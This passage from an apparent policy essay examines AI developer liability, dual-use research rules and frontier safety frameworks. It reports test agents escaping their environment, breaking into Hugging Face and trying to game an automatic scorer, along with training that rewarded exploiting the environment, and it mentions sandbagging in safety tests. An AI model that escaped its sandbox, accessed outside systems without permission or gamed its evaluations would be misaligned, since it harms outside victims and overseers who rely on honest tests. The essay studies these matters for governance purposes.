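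A developer that took reasonable care already has a defence in negligence, so the shield would mainly help developers that didn't take it. The shield would also protect careful developers from jurors' hindsight bias, and the drawbridge experiment suggests that this benefit is real.

The bill could also favor developers who do not know the risks of their models. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so a company with a 30 percent forecast in its files is more exposed to liability than one that never made a forecast. The protocol is supposed to prevent this, because it has to describe how the company tests for critical harms. But the publishing requirements do not apply if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model and one it has already evaluated. In March 2026, a developer with a model like Opus 4.6, which rarely wrote working exploits,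 might have assumed that the next model would be similar and skipped the tests that would have proved it wrong. A court could reject that assumption as unreasonable, but only after the harm had occurred.

OpenAI supports the bill, saying the bill's approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that Anthropic opposes it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities usually ignores the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

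Anthropic backs a rival bill, SB 3261. It would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and would set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Developers would be liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

*SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) never got out of committee. The state senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent it back to the committee that assigns bills when the last extension ran out on 22 May. It was still there in mid-June, and it will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the term ends in January 2027.

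### The senators' proposal

Some US senators want to make it easier to establish liability for hacking by AI agents. On 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill with both criminal and civil liability.

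The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the main federal law against hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than reckless design.

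It also refers to the capability rather than the harm. By late 2026, the developer of almost any leading programming model should know that the model can hack, even if the company didn't train it to. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That is a sensible test for a court deciding who pays for the damage, but a low standard for sending someone to prison, which Murphy said executives could face. Under the Model Penal Code, a crime requires at least recklessness unless the legislature clearly says otherwise.

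Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that the need to prove intent could limit existing hacking laws, because lawmakers wrote them with human offenders in mind. He saw a place for criminal law but encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

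### What published warnings prove

AI companies have been unusually open about the dangers of their own products. In November 2026, four advocacy organisations quoted some of these warnings in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* asks a California court for orders against the companies, not damages. It alleges that the companies know their systems do not reliably act as intended and know of no dependable way to control them. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

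The complaint quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. According to the complaint, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe involving AI could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

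American courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements as evidence against it. These statements make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody could have imagined a disaster, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular model. Amodei's 25 percent estimate covers the future of AI as a whole, including other companies' future models, so it does not show what he expected of any one release. Altman spoke before OpenAI existed. Investors may also sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of the documents it gives them, so a warning there need not mean that the company thinks the event is likely.

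A specific warning is stronger evidence of knowledge than a general one. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in every major operating system, so it could not plausibly deny knowing about that capability. But it also restricted access to the model when it published the finding, which is evidence that it took the risk seriously. If a company published the same finding and then sold the model to anyone, its own report would be evidence that it was reckless.

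One objection is that companies will stop warning people if courts hold their warnings against them. American evidence law deals with a similar problem. If a shopkeeper repairs a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove negligence, partly because judges do not want to discourage repairs. No such general rule covers warnings given before an accident. Excluding them all would go too far, since courts would lose the best evidence of what a company knew. Judges could instead give little weight to general statements about AI and much more to statements about a particular model.

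### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 agents took part. METR and Redwood Research, which examined the incident at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

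According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but the employees on call decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI accepts in its report on the incident that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

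OpenAI maintains that the agents' behaviour was unintended, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone there wanted a break-in. But its training may have encouraged the behaviour. In some training tasks, agents exploited weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools failed, and received rewards for the results. A developer that rewards success without checking how agents achieved it can strengthen a habit it did not intend.

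OpenAI knew that its models could hack, since it was testing how well they did it, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI expected harm to outsiders. If the staff who saw the signals in May and June realised that the agents might attack another company, and carried on without a good reason, that would be recklessness. If they wrongly believed that the problem was harmless or confined to OpenAI, it would look more like negligence.

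IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Hawley has already called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", but the published facts do not yet settle whether it was. Investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the alerts that mattered, whereas the employees on call may have seen many that led nowhere. Still, the signals date from before the intrusion, so they show what OpenAI could have known at the time. The most useful evidence would be notes of why the employees let the test continue.

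The company's state of mind may also matter in a lawsuit that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed on 29 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-access law and seeks an order to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The California law applies to people who "knowingly" gain or cause access, and OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. A court may have to decide whether what employees knew in June is enough to meet that requirement.

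Other developers will find it harder to claim they didn't know about the risk. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A company that now sees similar warning signs and keeps its test running would be much easier to call reckless.

### Does liability reward not looking?

Ramakrishnan's worry about investigation applies to all these rules. A developer that studies its model's dangers creates a record, which a victim's lawyers can use to show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew it might. Proof of that knowledge can lead to punitive damages. The record may also help the company by showing that it took care, but Ramakrishnan thinks a self-interested developer could still decide it is safer not to investigate.

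He does not think strict liability would fix this. If a developer publishes its model's weights and criminals run the model on their own computers, victims will struggle to prove which model the criminals used, whereas a developer that runs the model itself may have logs that prove it. Under either rule, the developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. But under negligence, it also has to consider that a jury may find that choice careless.

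In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. As Ochoa explains, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids confirming it. A developer would meet this description if it were 90 percent sure its model could write exploits and cancelled the test so that nobody could prove it knew.

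But the doctrine doesn't cover most of the cases that worry Ramakrishnan. The Court said that neither recklessness nor negligence is enough for wilful blindness, so the doctrine probably doesn't reach a company that puts the chance of the capability at 30 percent and doesn't test for it, or one that never asks about it. A developer could even avoid the doctrine by discouraging its researchers from making forecasts.

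A duty to test does more, because in negligence, failing to run a cheap and useful test can itself be the careless act, whatever the developer believed. In the earlier Hand formula example, testing first cost the developer an expected $6.7 million and avoided an expected loss of $10 million, so society is better off if the developer tests. Whether the duty changes the developer's behaviour depends on how often victims can prove their case.

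If victims of an untested model win only 40 percent of the time, though, the company expects to pay $4 million in damages, and skipping the tests saves it money. It has a financial reason to test only if victims win more than about two-thirds of the time. Courts can raise victims' chances by relaxing the rules of proof. Ramakrishnan cites a decision by Judge Guido Calabresi under which a jury may infer causation if the defendant's carelessness made a certain kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident happened. A company that ran no tests could not then rely so easily on the lack of test results.

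Legislatures could also increase the damages developers owe if they failed to investigate a harmful incident or never hired independent experts to look for such risks. Ramakrishnan includes both in a list of options. In the example, doubling the damages would raise the expected cost of not testing from $4 million to $8 million, enough to make testing worthwhile.

A safe harbour, such as the one in SB 3444, instead protects companies that meet certain conditions. The bill would give developers a reason to test and publish, but it would also excuse them if they carelessly ignored what they found. American aviation has a narrower rule, under which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a test result to seek punitive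 damages if the developer had quickly reported it and acted on it, while still letting victims claim compensation.

After Hugging Face made the intrusion public, OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 agent transcripts and published its own account of the signals it had missed. This shows that the threat of liability does not always silence a company, but it is weak evidence of what a developer would do about a danger that only it knew of. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to damages would fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks before anyone is hurt, and to give independent parties the power to check that they do.

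## Anticipated results in dual-use research rules

Biologists who work with dangerous germs already have duties like those Ramakrishnan wants for AI developers. In the United States, federally funded scientists doing such work have to consider what an experiment could produce as well as what it is for, and have to stop if it produces something dangerous that nobody predicted. These rules grew largely out of arguments about two lines of virus research, one with a surprising result and one with an expected one.

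### Mousepox and bird flu

In 2001, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra reported on an attempt to control the mice that sometimes overrun Australian farms. They had altered mousepox, a virus that does not infect people, to try to make mice infertile. Instead, the altered virus killed mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, as well as many vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so other scientists worried that someone could use the finding to make smallpox deadlier.

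The team had not expected this. But Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs replied in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (2001) that earlier published experiments had given reason to expect it. If they were right, the result was foreseeable even though the team did not foresee it.

Ten years later, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. H5N1 rarely spreads from person to person, but it has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it. The teams wanted to learn whether the virus could gain this ability in nature, so a transmissible virus was the result they were testing for. An American advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details, but changed its mind after the teams revised their papers, and both papers appeared in 2012. Yandell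 reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that bird flu researchers voluntarily halted their work until January 2013, and that the US government outlined new policies for such research the next month.

Nobody in either case wanted to hurt people, so a ban on research with a harmful purpose would have stopped neither project. A rule about the results scientists aim for would have covered only the bird flu work. To cover the mousepox work in advance, a rule would have to include results that scientists should expect but do not want.

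### The "reasonably anticipated" standard

In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, discussed the mousepox work in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, and recommended that experts review them before they began. It defined these experiments by what they would do rather than by the researchers' motives.

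The government then set up the advisory board that later considered the bird flu papers. In 2007, the board proposed defining "dual use research of concern" as research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops or the environment.

A 2012 federal policy adopted this wording for government-funded work with 15 dangerous germs and toxins. A 2014 companion policy made universities and other institutions responsible for reviewing the work. It covered research that produced, aimed to produce or could reasonably be expected to produce any of seven effects, such as making a germ more transmissible. Mousepox was not one of the 15 agents, so neither policy would have covered the Canberra experiment.

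The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined these rules with a 2017 framework for pathogens that could cause pandemics, and covered many more agents. It also defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen. However, an outcome they consider technically possible but highly unlikely does not qualify.

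The U.S. government explained in its guidance on the policy that a reasonably anticipated outcome need not be the most likely one, or even have a 50 percent chance of happening. For example, an influenza experiment needs review if experts think it will probably weaken the virus but could make it spread more easily. A hypothesis counts as an expectation, so scientists cannot test whether a virus will become more transmissible and then call that result unexpected. They may judge the likelihood on their own, but they have to consider what other experts would think.

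This standard is close to foreseeability in negligence law, since it depends on what a competent person would expect. It requires much less certainty than tort law's substantial-certainty test for intention. The lower threshold makes sense because research that meets it only has to be reviewed, whereas a court that finds intention may punish someone.

If the same standard applied to AI, Developer B would need a review for a model it thought had a 30 percent chance of learning to write exploits. A 1 percent chance is harder to classify. Experts might call that outcome highly unlikely, but the influenza example also mentions how serious an escape would be. This suggests a smaller chance may count as non-trivial when the possible harm is larger.

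### Who judges, and what happens after a surprise

Under the 2024 policy, the lead scientist makes the first judgment when proposing the research and reassesses it as the work proceeds. A committee of at least five people at the institution checks that judgment, weighs risks against benefits and drafts a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency then decides whether the benefits justify the risks.

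Work that could produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen also goes to a panel at the agency's parent department. The panel's officials must not report directly to the head of the body that would fund the work. They must be satisfied that no safer method could answer the same scientific question equally well.

Biology can produce results nobody anticipated, and the policy provides for them. If a covered result appears midway, the scientist must stop work and notify the institution and the funder. The committee then does the review it would have done at the start, and the research may resume if the funder approves. A scientist who honestly failed to predict the result has not broken the rules, but ignoring it and carrying on does break them.

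A monitoring alert came before the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI's employees could decide whether to stop the test. A halting rule would have required them to stop it first and investigate afterwards, but would also have interrupted some tests unnecessarily.

### The 2025 order and its replacement

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It called for a replacement policy within 120 days and for the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.

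The order covered research that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes similar to those in the earlier policies. It did not mention outcomes that scientists should anticipate. If a project had a well-known 30 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible but the scientists were seeking something else, the order, read literally, would not have covered the project until the virus had become more transmissible.

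The deadline passed in September 2025 with no new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was still paying for risky virus studies. The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July, more than fourteen months after the order. It covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome, so expected results can again bring research under the policy even if no one seeks them.

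The rules also limit themselves to results that could do serious harm, but they differ in how a result brings research under them.

| Rule | Result the scientists aim for | Result they should expect | Result that actually occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 policy | Needs review | Needs review | Needs review |
| 2024 policy | Needs review, because a hypothesis counts as an expectation | Needs review | Work halts until a review |
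| May 2025 order | Funding suspended | Not mentioned | Funding suspended |
| July 2026 policy | No federal funding | No federal funding if the risk is substantial; independent review if the result is possible | Work halts immediately |

The 2026 policy has no list of germs, so it could cover the mousepox experiment. The altered virus overcame a vaccine, and the policy counts dangerous information among the possible harms to society.

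Scientists must now state in writing, before applying for funding, whether their research meets either definition. If it might, they and their institution's committee assess it, and a single independent government-wide body then recommends whether to fund it. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their research was not covered.

If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must halt it and tell the funder within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails "to recognize and report unanticipated" research of this kind can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. So scientists may be held responsible for failing to notice a result they could not have predicted.

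Staying ignorant also carries legal risk. The policy makes compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. That law treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so a scientist who signs the statement without checking may be worse off than one who checks and makes an honest mistake.

Some supporters of tighter rules find the new wording unclear. The policy does not define "substantial risk", although a ban depends on it. It repeats the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated" almost word for word, but uses it to define "has the potential". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter controls, said that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen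 Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. A bill before the U.S. Congress would instead put the "reasonably anticipated" wording into law and create a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

Much of the new system does not exist yet. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed the NIH's requirements as pending, and research that the NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remained on hold.

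The policy works mainly through federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2025 order called for a strategy on research conducted without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered. The 2026 policy requires institutions that take federal money to report their privately funded work of this kind, but acknowledges that stopping such work everywhere would take a new law.

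### Where purpose is decisive

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry, research or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

A city may store chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same gas becomes a chemical weapon if an army plans to release it on a town. Inspectors do not have to accept the holder's stated purpose. A small waterworks with enough chlorine for a hundred cities would have to justify the amount. Similarly, an AI company that said it wanted a better programming assistant would have to justify training it heavily on breaking into computer systems.

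Foreseeability would be useless as a test for chlorine, because everyone knows it can kill, including the people who use it to clean water. Purpose distinguishes a waterworks from an army. But nearly everyone who researches dangerous germs has a good purpose, so what an experiment may produce is more informative than why it is done. AI developers are much more like these biologists, because few of them want to help criminals and a rule based on purpose would clear almost all of them.

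The treaty also prohibits conduct that a government can be expected to recognise as wrong, whereas the research rules determine which legitimate projects need closer review. A developer can therefore pass the purpose test and still be required to undergo a review.

### What scientists owe for what they foresee

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) that scientists have the same basic duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence, which Douglas defines much as the law does. The value of knowledge can help justify a risk, but it does not excuse scientists from thinking about that risk.

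According to Douglas, scientists could hand this duty to someone else, but that person would need enough authority to watch their work closely and overrule them. Scientists who want to run their own laboratories therefore have a reason to keep the duty. Likewise, an AI company that wants to decide for itself what to train has a weak case for leaving the consequences to regulators.

On this account, the bird flu teams knew what they might create, so one can ask whether they were reckless. The answer depends on the benefits of the research and on how safely they worked. If Müllbacher and Lobigs were right about the published evidence, the question is whether the mousepox team was negligent in missing it.

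Suzanne Uniacke discussed double effect in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use* (2013). A scientist who publishes a finding to help vaccine makers does not intend a terrorist to use it, and the vaccine does not depend on the terrorist's use of it. The hard questions are therefore about proportion and care, as they are for Developer A and Developer B.

In *Taking Due Care* (2008), Frida Kuhlau and colleagues proposed five conditions for deciding which duties it is reasonable to place on life scientists. The harm must fall within scientists' professional responsibility, be reasonably foreseeable, and outweigh the benefits. Scientists must also be able to do something about it, and nobody else should be able to prevent it more easily. Kuhlau and colleagues concluded that scientists should consider how others could misuse their research, protect sensitive materials and knowledge,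 and report worrying activities. They did not think scientists have a general duty to prevent bioterrorism.

Kuhlau and colleagues limited these duties to harm that is foreseeable and highly probable. The American rules apply at much lower probabilities. The two positions are compatible if a small chance of disaster requires a review, but a scientist has to give up the work only when the risk is much greater. The 2026 policy does roughly this, requiring a review when dangers are possible and banning the work when they are substantial.

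Defenders of free inquiry object that nobody can predict where research will lead, and that scientists will avoid useful questions if asking them means months of paperwork. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but makes a similar complaint about the 2026 policy, arguing that stopping everything in the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

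This objection is stronger against a ban than against a review. Under the 2024 policy, reviewers asked whether scientists could answer the same question with a safer method, so scientists could often keep the question and change the experiment. Freedom of inquiry also does not normally include a right to expose strangers to risk without their consent. But every extra review takes time away from research, and if nearly all reviewed projects turn out to be harmless, the lost time may outweigh the benefit.

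### A drug-discovery model turned around

An experiment published in 2022 connects the arguments about biology with those about AI. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had an AI model that proposed new medicines and used predictions of toxicity to avoid harmful ones. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues had the model favour toxic molecules instead, but did not make any of the molecules it proposed. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic.

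*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* describes the experiment, and in it the researchers admit that they had never considered this misuse in years of designing drugs with computers. A model that can recognise toxic molecules in order to avoid them can obviously also help someone look for them. The company intended its model to predict toxicity, and it could have foreseen that the model could also be used to design toxic molecules, but it did not.

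The existing rules would not have helped. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to chemicals held for a hostile purpose, and this case involved no chemicals and no hostile purpose. The American research policies applied to germs and biological toxins. But a reviewer who read a short description of the model could have spotted the danger before the company built it, because the model had a narrow purpose and the harmful use simply reversed it.

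### Reviewing AI models before training

Several researchers have proposed such reviews. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) argued that the framework for dual-use research also suits language models, if one redefines its categories. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) redefined them for models trained on biological data, matching each experimental outcome in the 2024 policy with something such a model might do, such as designing changes that help a virus escape immunity. They recommended that developers test for these capabilities before release, starting with those that could contribute to a pandemic, and not rely on lists of particular germs.

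In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) propose reviewing models earlier, before training. They cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5 percent had any safeguards against misuse. Many developers publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the model. A model would need review if experts could reasonably anticipate a dangerous capability, or if the developer planned to train it on sensitive data about pathogens. Reviewers would then score the risks and benefits and recommend precautions, such as filtering the data or restricting access. Reviews would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory if they worked well.

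The proposal is practical for biological models because developers usually build them to do something specific. EVEScape, for instance, predicts which mutations will let a virus evade immunity, and its developers knew before they started that it would do this. Hanke and colleagues contrast such models with general-purpose AI, whose dangerous biological capabilities emerge unintentionally and are usually handled by testing the finished model and adding safeguards.

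A capability can be reasonably anticipated even if nobody intended it. The exploit-writing skill that followed Opus 4.6 probably met that standard, whether or not anyone trained for it. Before each large training run, a developer could list a few dangerous capabilities and estimate the chance of each, much as a biologist checks a proposed experiment against seven outcomes.

The definition's reliance on expert opinion suits AI less well. If a developer had consulted the experts whose forecast for the virology test was wrong by years, those experts might have called the capability technically possible but highly unlikely, and no review would have followed. For AI, reviewers should probably give more weight to trends in test results than biologists would, and test partly trained models in case the forecast is wrong.

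Deciding what to review is also hard. A funder can block one experiment and let the rest of a project go ahead, but a training run produces many capabilities together. Reviewers could instead examine separable parts of the run, such as a set of biological data or hacking exercises. As with data filtering, this would work better for biology than for hacking.

Stopping is also harder in AI development. A laboratory that makes a virus it did not want can destroy it and keep its other work. If an AI company finds a dangerous skill in a half-trained model, that skill is in the same weights as everything the company wants to sell. The company can pause training, restrict who uses the model and get an outside opinion, but deleting the model would mean giving up all its benefits. Applying a ban like the one on dangerous gain-of-function research to general-purpose models would therefore mean losing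 far more benefits, and a duty to pause and report would be easier to justify.

Governments have so far asked little of AI developers under research rules. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable the design of dangerous germs. According to Hanke and colleagues, a 2025 statement by UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, likewise names AI as a possible source of misuse and encourages researchers to seek independent advice.

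The 2026 American policy does not cover purely computational work, including designing new germs on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous germ in the laboratory. The White House will have a group of agencies monitor developments in AI and biology instead of restricting the models, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). *Virologist Opinions*, an interview study, offers one argument for restraint, warning that badly designed rules could limit the benefits of AI while doing little to reduce biological risk.

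Companies that make synthetic DNA provide another checkpoint in biology. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking Congress to require these companies to screen their orders. NIH-funded researchers will have to buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy by July 2027. Screening can stop a dangerous order whatever the AI developer intended or foresaw, but researchers have found that AI can redesign some sequences to evade it. Hacking has no similar checkpoint, because an exploit needs no materials and can run as soon as a model has written it.

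## How frontier safety frameworks treat unintended capabilities

Governments wrote the rules on anticipated results in biology, but AI developers have mostly written their own, called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

In all three frameworks, the safeguards a developer must add depend on what its model can do, whether or not the developer intended the capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats models' goals similarly. It recommends that developers of very capable models show either that they have not trained dangerous goals into the models, "deliberately or inadvertently", or that, for some other reason, the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

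A developer can only list and test for dangers that someone has thought of, so what it expects matters much more than what it aims for.

### From a list of dangers to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts by choosing which capabilities to follow. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
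2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: people could not already do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

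Hacking, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria, none of which concerns the developer's purpose. But the second criterion excludes capabilities that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI can put these in a "Research Category", which it studies without setting thresholds. One example is sandbagging, in which a model does worse in safety tests than it would in real use.

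OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each tracked capability. A model has High hacking ability if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It has Critical ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

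Forecasts affect when testing happens. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, but it tests a model still in training only if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. If Developer B followed this framework, its 30 percent forecast would be a good reason to test early, while a company that had made no forecast might wait until training was over.

The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. They begin with automated tests and can follow these with slower studies by experts. OpenAI chooses warning scores for the automated tests in advance. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because methods for eliciting them keep improving.

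OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a deputy, who decides. A model with High ability needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one with Critical ability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

A developer's aims can still be useful evidence in this process. A company that has rewarded its model for writing exploits has more reason to expect that skill and test for it early.

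### Capabilities that are missing from the list, early or uncertain

Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for four capabilities. The first two are helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and replacing the rare experts needed to make new ones. The third concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors, and the fourth concerns automating research. The policy has no threshold for hacking, and it did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Under OpenAI's framework, the same skill could have stopped the model's development. A company's obligations can therefore depend more on which company's framework applies than on how the skill arose.

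Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. The company sets "critical capability levels" by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. It also sets lower alert thresholds so that tests give some warning before a model reaches a critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for hacking, and Google began preparing in case a later version reached the critical level within months.

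| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability outside the list | Must explain in regular Risk Reports how it chose the threats it assessed, and may pause voluntarily | Can add a category after a periodic review, or study the capability first | Can add capability levels as its understanding of the risks improves |
| A capability that arrives early | Analyses a significantly more capable model separately when it releases it | Tests updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, and starts on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Uses alert thresholds to get a warning before the next round of tests |
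| A capability that tests cannot rule out | Has no general rule, but has added safeguards as a precaution | Can order deeper tests, but has no explicit rule for the meantime | Assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response |

How often a company tests also affects how early it notices a capability. Anthropic's first policy required full assessments every three months. In 2024, it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to rush their tests. By METR's latest estimate, models' time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. Anthropic also analyzes much stronger models separately, which partly makes up for the longer interval.

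Uncertain test results are harder to handle, and the outcome depends largely on what the company has to show. Anthropic's 2024 policy required it to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under the 2026 policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research "if we determine" that it meets certain conditions. Suppose the tests leave a 30 percent chance that it does. The 2024 policy would require stronger safeguards, because the company has not shown that the model is far enough below the threshold. The 2026 policy might not require them, because the company has not determined that the model crossed the threshold, but the company would still have to discuss the risk in its reports.

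Anthropic has sometimes chosen caution when it was unsure what a model could do. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. In February 2026, it said that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

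OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 included, as one of its five main elements, a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version has no process of that name, and its list of twelve key changes does not mention the removal. OpenAI still reviews its categories periodically and takes outside advice, so it could notice a new danger. But reviewing existing categories is easier than searching for unidentified ones, and a company under pressure to release a model can more easily let the search lapse if nobody is assigned to it.

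### Astra in August 2026

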